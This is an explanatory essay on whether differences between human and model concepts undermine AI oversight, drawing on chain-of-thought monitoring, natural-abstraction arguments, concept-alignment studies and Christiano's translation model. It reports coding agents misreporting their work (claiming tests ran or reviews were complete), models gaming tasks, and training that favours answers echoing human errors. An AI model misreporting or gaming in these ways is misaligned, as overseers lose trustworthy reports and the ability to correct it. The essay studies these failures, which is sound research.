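# Whether differences between human and machine concepts cause misunderstandings that matter for AI oversight

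## Where does human oversight of AI depend on shared concepts?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task. Many of these systems are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can take instructions and answer in ordinary words. Some work as agents. A coding agent, for instance, takes a goal, edits files, runs commands and reports what it did. An overseer is the person, or the AI monitor acting for a person, who checks a model and can approve, correct or stop it.

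Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) includes the third condition. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers "to correctly interpret" a system's output, override it, or stop the system.

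Human oversight depends on shared concepts when an overseer interprets a model's reports. An overseer who reads that a program is "safe" or "tested" can understand the report correctly only if the model applies the word to roughly the same cases as the overseer does.

### What a concept is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main philosophical views of what concepts are: mental representations, abilities (such as the ability to tell cats from non-cats), or abstract objects that serve as the meanings of words. The ability is what matters for oversight, and it can be described without deciding whether a machine has a mind. A concept here is therefore whatever a person or a model uses to sort cases into those that fall under a word or category and those that do not. A concept mismatch exists when a person and a model sort some cases differently, often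 while using the same word.

Two people's concepts may differ only in some cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. If two people both say "green" but one of them means grue, they will agree about every emerald they have examined so far and disagree about the first one that a miner digs up after that date.

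People also differ from one another in their ordinary concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) cite an old finding that people disagree more about atypical cups and bowls than about typical ones. In their first experiment, they asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Participants gave the same answer 88% of the time when asked a question twice, but two participants picked at random agreed only about half the time. Participants nonetheless expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many really did. Judging similarity is a looser task than deciding what counts as a finch, so this level of disagreement surely overstates how often people sort birds differently. The participants' unawareness of their differences matters more for oversight,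 because an overseer who doesn't suspect a difference has no reason to ask about it.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways. An examiner can therefore ask a student a few well-chosen questions and infer from good answers that the student understands the concept. The same inference works for a model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble human ones.

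### Where oversight relies on a shared word

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its billing software. The agent corrects a rounding error and reports that the fix is "tested". The engineer who decides whether the fix goes live takes this to mean that the agent ran the tests (small programs that check whether the software gives the right results) and that they passed. But this agent uses "tested" for any change that has tests, whether or not they have been run.

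Different concepts of "tested" could cause trouble well before the agent reports anything. If the company's rules tell the agent to release only tested code, the agent may release code that it counts as tested but the company doesn't. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) describe a milder case, a request to make a poster "visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person who asks has bold shapes and little text in mind, but the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. They point out that such differences can stay hidden while both sides use the same words. The person who asked for the poster can see the result and object, but nobody may notice that a release broke the company's rule until something fails.

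Human oversight also depends on shared concepts in a second place, the answers and reports that AI systems give, which people increasingly rely on in software work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that developers rarely follow each of an agent's actions, so its report often becomes the main account of what it changed and established. Later agents that pick up the task rely on the same account.

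An overseer may also read the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a task before it answers or acts. The engineer might read "the fix is tested, so I can release it" there and take it as confirmation of the report, even though both texts use "tested" in the agent's own sense rather than the engineer's.

Finally, oversight depends on shared concepts when researchers interpret a model's internals. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that they treat as standing for something, and give each a short label in human language. If they label a feature "code that has passed its tests" when it is active wherever test files are present, anyone who watches that feature will mistake the presence of test files for evidence that the code has passed. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position*, start from the premise that humans and machines have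 differing concepts, and conclude that understanding a model's internals is partly a communication problem that existing human vocabulary cannot solve.

### Why developers read chains of thought

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give the main argument for overseeing a model by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes as it reasons. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, which passes information upward through a stack of layers each time it produces a small piece of text. Information in a later layer can get back to an earlier one only through the text the model has already written. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. If the most dangerous actions, such as sabotage that avoids detection, require long reasoning,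 some of that reasoning must appear in writing.

Models also tend to write down their reasoning when they do not need to. Korbak and colleagues regard this tendency as less robust than the need to reason in writing, but still useful, because models that exploited flaws in their tasks have written phrases like "Let's hack" beforehand. The way models are trained helps to explain why they write such things. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, but the developer can choose to score only the final result, not the chain of thought. Training then puts less pressure on the chain of thought to look good than on the answer.

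This argument shows that the text contains information, but not that a reader can recover it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle give its words "completely different meanings", which would defeat most monitoring. They reply on empirical grounds that models learn from human writing first, and so by default keep using language much as people do. Relying on this default means assuming shared concepts, and the default can weaken. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) said that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways and that the effect on monitoring was unclear.

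In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) train models to write chains of thought that carry more information about the output. A model could do this by inventing a private code, in which a given text comes to precede different outputs than before. Holding the overall mix of outputs steady would not prevent this, so they penalise changes in the mix of outputs that follows a given prompt and chain of thought. The method ties meanings to those the model had before this training, so it leaves in place any existing mismatch with human meanings.

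### From a mismatch to a failure of oversight

A mismatch can exist for years and harm nobody. Four links must all hold before it becomes an oversight failure:

1. The two concepts pick out different cases, and such a case arises.
2. A shared word or label hides the difference.
3. The overseer draws a false conclusion.
4. The conclusion changes a decision, and no other check catches it.

In the billing example, the first link needs a job on which tests exist but have not run, and such jobs may be rare. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports on an experiment with four coding agents. The two agents whose actions the author's software could read ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. This is good news about those agents, but an agent that also ran the tests each time and had an odd sense of "tested" would look normal until the test environment failed to start.

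Training can leave this kind of gap open. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest this as one of two explanations for why agents falsely report finished work. If the training tasks were so easy that a model always did what it reported, nothing in training distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The model could then start claiming work it hadn't done once the work took more effort. They did not test this explanation, which concerns what a model learns to pursue, but training could leave the boundary of a word's meaning unsettled for the same reason.

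The second link breaks if the agent writes "tests written, not run". An unfamiliar term might also break it, because an engineer is more likely to ask what it means. The third link is the misreading, in which an overseer takes a model's output to mean something other than what it stands for in the model. An engineer who has learned how this agent uses "tested" avoids this misreading, even though the mismatch remains.

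As for the fourth link, many companies run all tests automatically before any release, which would stop the faulty fix regardless of what was in the report. A second human reader might add little, because two engineers who both take "tested" to mean "ran and passed" will approve the same report. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that further review can fix mistakes caused by reviewers' fallibility, but not those they miss because they lack the understanding needed to find that type of failure.

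A failure requires every link in the chain, so the probability of failure on a given task is the probability of the first link multiplied by the probability of each later link given the ones before it. If each of the four probabilities were one half, for illustration, one task in sixteen would end in failure. Evidence that human and machine concepts differ helps estimate only the first probability.

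### Misreading and the failures that resemble it

Suppose the engineer approves the agent's fix, customers receive wrong bills, and it turns out that the tests never ran on the released code. The engineer misread the agent's report that the fix was "tested". The agent meant that it had written tests, which it could not run because the test environment had failed to start. A rule defining what "tested" requires would probably have prevented the misunderstanding.

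That rule would not help against deception, in which the model tries to make someone believe something false. Here the agent means the same thing by "tested" as the engineer does. It has a record showing that no test ran, but writes "tested" to make the engineer believe that one did. The lie works because the agent and the engineer share the concept of testing. The remedies are records that the agent cannot alter and training that does not reward the lie.

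Leaving something out of a report can mislead a reader even when they understand every word. For example, if an agent's report lists the changed lines but never mentions tests, the engineer assumes that the agent followed the usual routine. Unreadable text is a different problem because the reader knows they can't understand it. An engineer who receives a report that says "tstd / hrn nul / fwd" can hold the release and ask what it means, but an engineer who misreads a report has no such warning.

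*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring texts on two aspects of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what it sees. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the relevant reasoning. The sentence "the fix is tested" could score well on both and still mislead if the model uses "tested" in a sense the reader doesn't share, because the word is just as easy to read.

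Plain error is the hardest problem to distinguish from a misunderstanding caused by different concepts. An agent may mean the same thing by "tested" as the engineer does, but wrongly report that the code was tested because it ran the tests on an old copy. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, warns against inferring a different concept from every odd classification. Someone who thinks arthritis can occur in muscles may share a doctor's concept, which refers to inflammation of the joints, and be mistaken about the disease. With a model, one can check whether it still uses the word after learning the missing fact. If an agent withdraws "tested" on learning that it used the wrong copy, it made an error. If it knows no test ran, does not intend to mislead and still says the code was tested, it has a different concept.

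Real reports rarely come with that much information. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports by coding agents against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In another of their cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin, ran a test that used a stand-in for the real program, and reported that the plugin should start normally. The test had passed, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. This looks like an error of inference, but an agent that counted success with a stand-in as "starting normally" would have written the same sentence. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether agents can build other agents, describes reports that code worked or had passed verification when the final version of the code, or of the part in question, had never been run. An agent could produce such a report because it lost track of its versions, because it lied,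 or because it counts checking an earlier draft as verifying the code.

Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files and recorded which files each agent opened. Among the runs that left at least one file unopened, the agent claimed a complete review in 53%, didn't mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%. These categories separate false claims from omissions. However, the criterion for a false claim deliberately requires no inference about intent, so it does not distinguish between deception, error and misreading.

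Yang and colleagues also collected cases in which a user objected to a claim and the agent conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. A concession suggests that the agent could apply the user's standard once someone raised it, which is some evidence against a mismatch in concepts. This evidence is weak because models also tend to echo users' views.

An overseer can easily check a model's report that it "tested" something. A log shows which commands ran, on which files and with what result, so the overseer can discover that the report was false even without knowing why. Logs don't show whether an action was "harmful" or an instruction "reasonable", so the overseer has much less evidence for checking how the model uses words like these.

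## How different are machine concepts from human ones?

Current AI models and people sort most familiar things into the same broad categories. They differ more in finer judgements, such as which birds are typical, and in what they associate with abstract words. Most measurements cover ordinary cases, but oversight can fail on a rare one. For unmeasured cases and future models, an overseer has to rely partly on general arguments about whether different kinds of learner should end up with the same concepts.

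### Why different learners might form the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world leads very different learners to similar concepts. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the hypothesis, which combines three claims: that a few summary facts about a system usually capture everything about it that matters from a distance, that many kinds of learner will find and use the same summaries, and that people's everyday words refer to these summaries. A gas, the standard example, contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone who wants to know whether the container will burn their hand needs only the temperature. Any learner that has to predict how a gas behaves would benefit from keeping track of temperature, whether or not anyone taught it the word.

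The hypothesis doesn't predict that everyone will have every concept. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an online essay, discusses a man who lacks the concept of a laptop computer. This would be evidence against the hypothesis if he were a programmer who used a laptop ten hours a day, but not if he had never come across one.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one learner's concept is certain to be recoverable from another's. Two learners, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂. Each explains what they see with a latent variable, a quantity that they infer rather than observe. Call Alice's latent A and Bob's latent B. The theorem makes two assumptions:

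- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob assign the same probability to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each latent accounts for the whole connection between the two parts. Once Alice knows A, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A). The same is true of Bob and B.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that anyone who knew B could work out A, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if A also satisfies a condition called redundancy. Redundancy means that X₁ alone determines A, and so does X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature of the gas is a natural latent. You can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once you know it, knowing how the molecules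 in one chunk move doesn't help you predict how those in the other move.

By mediation, any information that X₁ and X₂ share must also be in B. If each part alone determines A, then A is information that they share, so B determines A. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, because each satisfies mediation trivially, and Alice's guarantee has to cover those choices, so each part alone must determine A. If the conditions are only nearly satisfied, someone who knows B will still have only a little uncertainty about A.

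For oversight, let Alice be the person and Bob the model. If a human concept is a natural latent, it can be recovered from the model's own latent, however strange that latent is. But the theorem's assumptions are hard to meet. A person and a model who expect different things in some rare situation don't agree on observables there. Many concepts that overseers need also seem to lack redundancy. In the billing example, one line in a log may be the only trace of whether the tests ran, so most parts of the project don't reveal whether the fix is "tested". The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the human concept can be recovered, although the two concepts may still match. Even when a human concept can be recovered from a model's internals, the model may not be using it when it writes the human word.

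### Convergence through shared data and pressure

A 2026 essay, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, makes a weaker claim, that learners form similar concepts when they have similar data and face similar pressures, such as the need to compress what they learn. It compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both had to move fast through water. Squid hunt in the same water but look very different, partly because they have no spine. The similarity between learners' concepts can likewise disappear when a learner's design or training changes.

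The essay's main example is image recognition. An ordinary classifier labels photographs of apples as people would. But someone who searches for a misleading image can add a pattern, barely visible to people, that makes the classifier label the picture a toaster with high confidence. The essay describes how Fort and colleagues reduced this problem by training classifiers to give consistent answers about the same picture at several resolutions. Attacks on the new classifiers had to make changes that people could recognise, such as turning an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. Both the ordinary and the new classifiers were trained on images from the internet, so the human-like concept depended on the classifier's design as well as on the data.

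If shared data produces much of the likeness, that is reassuring about today's language models, because they learn from human writing. Another essay, *an ontology of representations limits of universality*, argues that AI systems are converging on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories", rather than on reality itself. The essay intends this as a criticism of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but such convergence would help overseers, who need models to share human categories rather than the universe's. Reinforcement learning may push models away from human categories, because a model can earn a high score with categories that no human writer uses. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises this worry about the concept of goodness, which a model could share with people in most situations but apply very differently once it is optimising hard.

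One commenter on the essay questions whether the two hypotheses differ much. The commenter argues that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, and that almost every learner faces them. But the commenter also guesses that different kinds of agent will not reliably share the human concept of "good".

### Yudkowsky's expectation of alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, expects much less similarity. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth suggests that this belief explains most of their disagreement. Wentworth argues that if human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's ontology (the set of things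 and categories it uses to represent the world), the AI could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words mean. If it had the goal of preserving humans, it would preserve whatever fit its own concept of "human". Researchers who studied its internals would find only rough correlations with human concepts. Wentworth gives this view a probability of perhaps 10–20%.

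Yudkowsky replied that the likeness would depend on the kind of concept. He expected noticeable likeness where an AI simply predicts the natural world, and said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less likeness in concepts of possible actions, and least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the thinker. His example was "easy to understand", because what people find easy depends on human effort. An AI that needs no effort for anything may have no such concept, and might instead classify problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He allowed that "easy to understand" might be general enough for an AI to have a version of it, but he counted human values and an AI's willingness to accept correction among the heavily reflective concepts.

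This gradation matters because reports contain words of all these kinds. "File" and "server" refer to things in the environment. "I checked this carefully", "the code is easy to maintain" and "I'm fairly sure" depend on what whoever is judging counts as care, ease or confidence. "Tested" is in between, because whether a test program ran is a fact about the computer, but how much testing is enough depends on a standard.

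Lucius Bushnaq objected in the same discussion that anything good at predicting people has to model what goes on inside them, so it will probably represent human values too. The objection seems strong for language models. To predict human writing, a model must predict when a person will call an explanation easy to understand, and learning the human concept would help it do that. It could still apply some other standard when it judges its own work. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that two people also have somewhat different concepts, so Yudkowsky needs to show that the differences between people and AIs are large enough to cause serious problems.

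### What Quine and Davidson imply

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first need a translation of "same", and each reading can be made to fit the answers by translating "same" differently. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say or do.

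Wentworth and Lorell describe the same problem for learners in general, which can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures. *Avoiding Conflict* (2021) makes a similar point about people, who can give matching answers on similarity tasks without having identical concepts.

An overseer who cares only about how a model sorts cases can ignore Quine's strangest alternatives, because a model that meant "undetached part of a rabbit" would still report rabbits on exactly the right occasions. But the overseer has seen only a small part of the model's behaviour, and two concepts that have matched so far can sort later cases differently, as green and grue do. Quine's argument is more of a problem for researchers who interpret a model's internals, because even if they knew all of its behaviour, they could not infer which structure produced it.

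Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that we cannot make sense of a language that is wholly untranslatable into ours. We can interpret a speaker only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true by our standards, which he called charity. If no such interpretation worked, we would have no grounds for thinking that the speaker was expressing concepts at all. We can therefore make sense of disagreement only where we already agree about much else. Davidson also thought that often no fact settles whether a disagreement is about words or about the world. If a friend sees a ketch and calls it a yawl (both are two-masted sailing boats), he may have misjudged the position of the second mast or may use "yawl" differently from us.

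People successfully discuss almost every subject with language models. If Davidson is right, the concepts these models express in words cannot be entirely alien, which counts against Yudkowsky's strong claim from 2022. But the argument allows any number of local mismatches, such as one over "tested", and it does not cover internal categories that a model never puts into words. Charity can also mislead an overseer. An engineer who reads every report in the way that makes most sense to engineers will take "tested" to mean that the tests passed.

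### How much people differ from one another

To interpret a difference between a person's concept and a model's, we need to know how much two people's concepts differ. Marti and colleagues asked participants which animals were more alike, and the participants often disagreed. They also asked about politicians. They then grouped participants with similar answers, using a statistical method that added a group only when the data justified it, and estimated that at least ten to thirty variants of a common noun's meaning exist in the population. The chance that two random people had the same variant ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. In a second experiment, people answered yes-or-no questions about features. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful.

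A model can be closer to each person than people are to one another without sharing any person's concept. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers gave one language model each of 25 concepts 20 times, asked for three words in response each time, and compared its answers with people's. The model was typically closer to individual people than people were to each other. We should expect this of anything near the average of people's answers. If people's average squared distance from the mean answer is σ², then the average squared distance between two random people is 2σ². A model that always gave the mean answer would have an average squared distance from people of σ², half as much, even if no person's answer was at the mean. For every concept, the model's answers also varied much less than people's did.

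*The One-Word Census* (2026) found a similar uniformity across 105 language models asked to name one member of a category. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for a tree, but only 31% of people's first answers. Orange made up 14% of people's first answers for a fruit, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers. The comparison is rough, because people listed as many examples as they could while models gave a single word. Of the models' answers, 92% also appeared in people's lists. A model that never names "tomato" when asked for a vegetable might still classify a tomato as one, so these results tell us about a category's most typical members rather than its boundary.

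### Categories and associations in language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and more than 40 language models categorize items. The human data came from three classic psychology studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, in which people judged how well items fit categories, such as whether a chair is a good example of furniture. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and tends to give related words similar embeddings. The researchers used an algorithm to group the items by their embeddings, then compared the groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.45 at their input layer and reached about 0.55 at their best layer. Larger models did not always score higher, and BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters,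 scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's embeddings reflected this, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress categories more aggressively than people do and lose some of their meaning. Part of their evidence is that the models' groups scored better than human categories on a measure that penalises spread within a group. That comparison favours the models, because the algorithm that formed their groups minimises spread.

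The method is also a limited test of concepts. It needed access to embeddings, so the study could not include closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. And a model might encode the fact that penguins are unusual birds in some form other than the distance between two words.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, compared what models and people associate with abstract nouns. They gave 21 models 293 nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. They then sorted the answers into four types: sensory and bodily experience, feelings and other internal states, social content, and word associations. For each type, they measured whether the nouns that prompted it most often in people also did so in models. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.38, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.25 and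 0.31. The researchers estimated that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Models produced more word associations and fewer internal states than people did, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

The gap was far smaller when the researchers asked for a rating on a named dimension, such as how strongly a noun relates to colour. The best models were then about 0.1 below the human ceiling. So the models seem to have most of the relevant knowledge but don't draw on it as people do when they write freely. Oversight involves both situations. An overseer who asks whether an action was harmful gets something like a rating, while an agent writing its own report chooses what to mention, which is more like free association.

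Surface agreement can also hide differences in structure. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' ratings of sentences matched human ratings fairly well, but their patterns of similarity between sentences matched much less closely. Groups of people correlated with each other at 0.95 or more.

These high human ceilings are compatible with Marti and colleagues' finding that individuals often disagree, because the ceilings come from comparing groups, and averaging over a group removes most individual differences. A model that falls short of such a ceiling differs from the average person, but not necessarily by more than one real person differs from another.

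### Human and machine vision

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) compared individual choices. They asked people and vision models to pick the odd one out of three images. Some sets contained three broadly different kinds of thing, some contained three things from one category, and some tested the boundary between categories. Guessing would match the majority human choice a third of the time. The table gives the range of the models' agreement with that choice, before and after the researchers trained them on human-like judgements.

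| Type of comparison | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The best models already matched people at category boundaries, the comparison that most closely tests concepts as ways of sorting cases. They were weakest at relating broadly different things. One model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because their images shared colours, textures or backgrounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two large models that handle both text and images, did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better.

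The researchers first adjusted one model to imitate a small set of human judgements, then used it to generate many more judgements and trained the other models on those. This also brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's. On comparisons of broadly different images, the trained models tended to be less certain when people took longer to judge, with correlations of about 0.5, whereas the original models showed almost no such relation. So training can remove much of a measured mismatch. The trained models scored higher than people on broad comparisons, but again this is because the researchers compared them with the majority choice, and a model that always picks the majority answer will agree with it more often than a typical person does.

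### Whether models are converging on one representation

Other researchers compare models with each other. If models with different designs and data arrive at the same representation, the structure of the world may explain why, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that models are converging on a shared representation of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. It also acknowledged that different kinds of data capture different information, which may prevent a complete match.

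Part of the early evidence came from a statistical artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. Larger models represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which produces more chance similarity, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The paper corrects for this by shuffling which image goes with which caption and measuring how much similarity remains. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common score. Agreement about which items are each other's neighbours remained after the correction.

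Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that this remaining agreement is coarse. For each item, they listed the ten nearest neighbours according to an image model and according to a language model, and measured how much the lists overlapped. The overlap was 13.5% in a collection of 1,024 items, but only 0.8% in one of 15 million. In a small collection, both models might match a photograph of a car with the only other car. In a large one, the image model finds a car in the same pose, and the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, still overlapped by 35–62% in the larger collections. Models that learn from different kinds of data thus seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Human concepts also draw on sight, touch and action, so there is reason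 to expect similar differences between people and models that learn mostly from text.

Models can also be similar for reasons other than the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more similar before training (0.864 on one score) than after (0.612), which means much of the similarity came from their shared design. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models reliably grouped words from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. This suggests that the models had learned which words occur together more than what the words mean.

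The strongest recent evidence for convergence comes from an experiment that changed a model's output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies, for each word, the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation roughly aligned these directions in language models with those in vision models. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a second model's internal activity for one region of an image. The second model, which handles both images and text, named a different object in that region as a result. The two models must therefore share enough structure for one to use the other's representation of an object. However, identifying an object in a picture is a far more concrete task than judging whether an action was reasonable.

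Similarity between models can be a problem for oversight. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models resembled each other much more than they resembled people. If a company uses one model to monitor another, both may therefore use "tested" in the same unusual sense, and the monitor would then approve a report that a person with full information would reject.

### Why high agreement can miss rare cases

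Suppose an agent and an engineer disagree about what counts as "tested" only when the test environment is down, which happens in one job in a thousand. An evaluator who checks 1,000 jobs at random has a 37% chance of missing the difference, and would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Measures of geometry can miss such a difference even with unlimited data. Suppose the engineer and the agent rank all possible fixes from least to most thoroughly tested, and their rankings are identical, so the correlation is perfect. The agent may still set a lower threshold and call a fix "tested" when the engineer would not. Approval depends on that threshold, which a similarity score doesn't measure because it compares how people and models arrange cases.

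Many similarity scores are also insensitive to fine distinctions. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found that reducing each vision network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its measured similarity to human brain activity. This is good evidence that vision networks and brains have something in common. It also means that two networks could differ in everything else they represent and still get nearly the same score.

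Machine and human concepts probably differ more in rare cases than in common ones. If training favors simple categories, a model can drop a distinction that rarely affects its score with little effect on its performance. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports that familiar concepts produced coherent internal representations in image classifiers, while unfamiliar or altered ones did not. Since people also disagree more about unusual cases, an evaluator should ask several people about each case before attributing a difference to the model. An evaluator who already suspects a particular mismatch can test for it directly instead of running thousands of random jobs. For example, they can switch off the test environment, give the agent a fix to make, and see whether it still reports that the fix is "tested".

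## Would truthful answers in human terms tell overseers what they need to know?

If overseers could ask a model any question and get a truthful answer in ordinary words, they could learn about most kinds of harm, because most harm has effects that people can describe. They might still miss a harm they didn't think to ask about, or one that works by changing how people judge things. Developers also lack a training method that guarantees a model will answer truthfully when they cannot check the answer themselves.

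### Two models of one world

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano devised a simple model of an AI that represents the world differently from the people who question it. Christiano doesn't think that human minds really work this way, but expects the same difficulty to arise in more realistic settings. In the model, a person's picture of the world has four parts:

- **States (S).** Each state is a possible course of events, such as a cat walking into a room and falling asleep.
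- **Prior (P).** This is the probability that the person gives each state before seeing any evidence.
- **Observations (Ω).** These are all the things the person might see, such as every video that a camera could record.
- **Observation map (O).** For each state, this gives the observation that the state would produce.

The AI has its own states S′, prior P′ and observation map O′, but it receives the same observations. Its states may divide the world differently. For example, a person thinks of solid objects and can ask how many are in a bag, while the AI might track small parts that move from one object to another. It might also classify plants without having a category for trees.

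To answer a question about trees, such an AI needs a translation map, c, which takes each state in S′ to the state in S that describes the same situation in human terms. Christiano assumes that a correct c exists. Write q for the question, ω for the video, and Answer for the step that reads the answer to q off a set of probabilities over human states. The answer that an overseer wants is then:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

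Working from the inside out, the AI infers which of its own states are likely given the video, translates the result into human states, and reads off the answer. But it could also answer in another way:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here the AI works out what the person would conclude from the video and reports that conclusion. This formula doesn't contain c and uses nothing the AI has inferred about the world beyond the video.

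### A real cat and a faked one

Suppose the question is whether there is a cat in a room, and the only evidence is a video. The numbers here are for illustration. Before watching, the person gives a probability of 0.500 to a real cat and 0.001 to an empty room with a video that someone has faked to show a cat. The remaining 0.499 goes to an empty room and a genuine video of it. The video shows a cat, which rules out that last possibility:

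P(real | video) = 0.500 / (0.500 + 0.001) ≈ 0.998

The AI starts from the same probabilities, but it picks up a faint pattern in the pixels. According to its model, this pattern appears in 95% of faked videos and in only one in 10,000 genuine ones. So it concludes:

P′(faked | video) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.500 × 0.0001) = 0.95

The person sees the same pixels, but their model treats the pattern as noise, equally likely in genuine and faked videos, so the probability of a real cat stays at 0.998. IntendedAnswer would report that the video is probably a fake, while HumanAnswer would report that there is almost certainly a cat.

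The person understands what a faked video is, so c's task is easy here, but they lack the AI's knowledge of the pattern. If the AI follows HumanAnswer, it applies "there is a cat" whenever a person would believe there is one. Its sense of the phrase matches the ordinary one whenever the person is right and differs when the person is fooled, which is the same kind of concept mismatch as green and grue.

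### Why training may favour HumanAnswer

Developers can only train a model on answers that they can check. HumanAnswer and IntendedAnswer give the same answer and earn the same score when the person checking is right. When that person makes a mistake, HumanAnswer scores better because it makes the same mistake.

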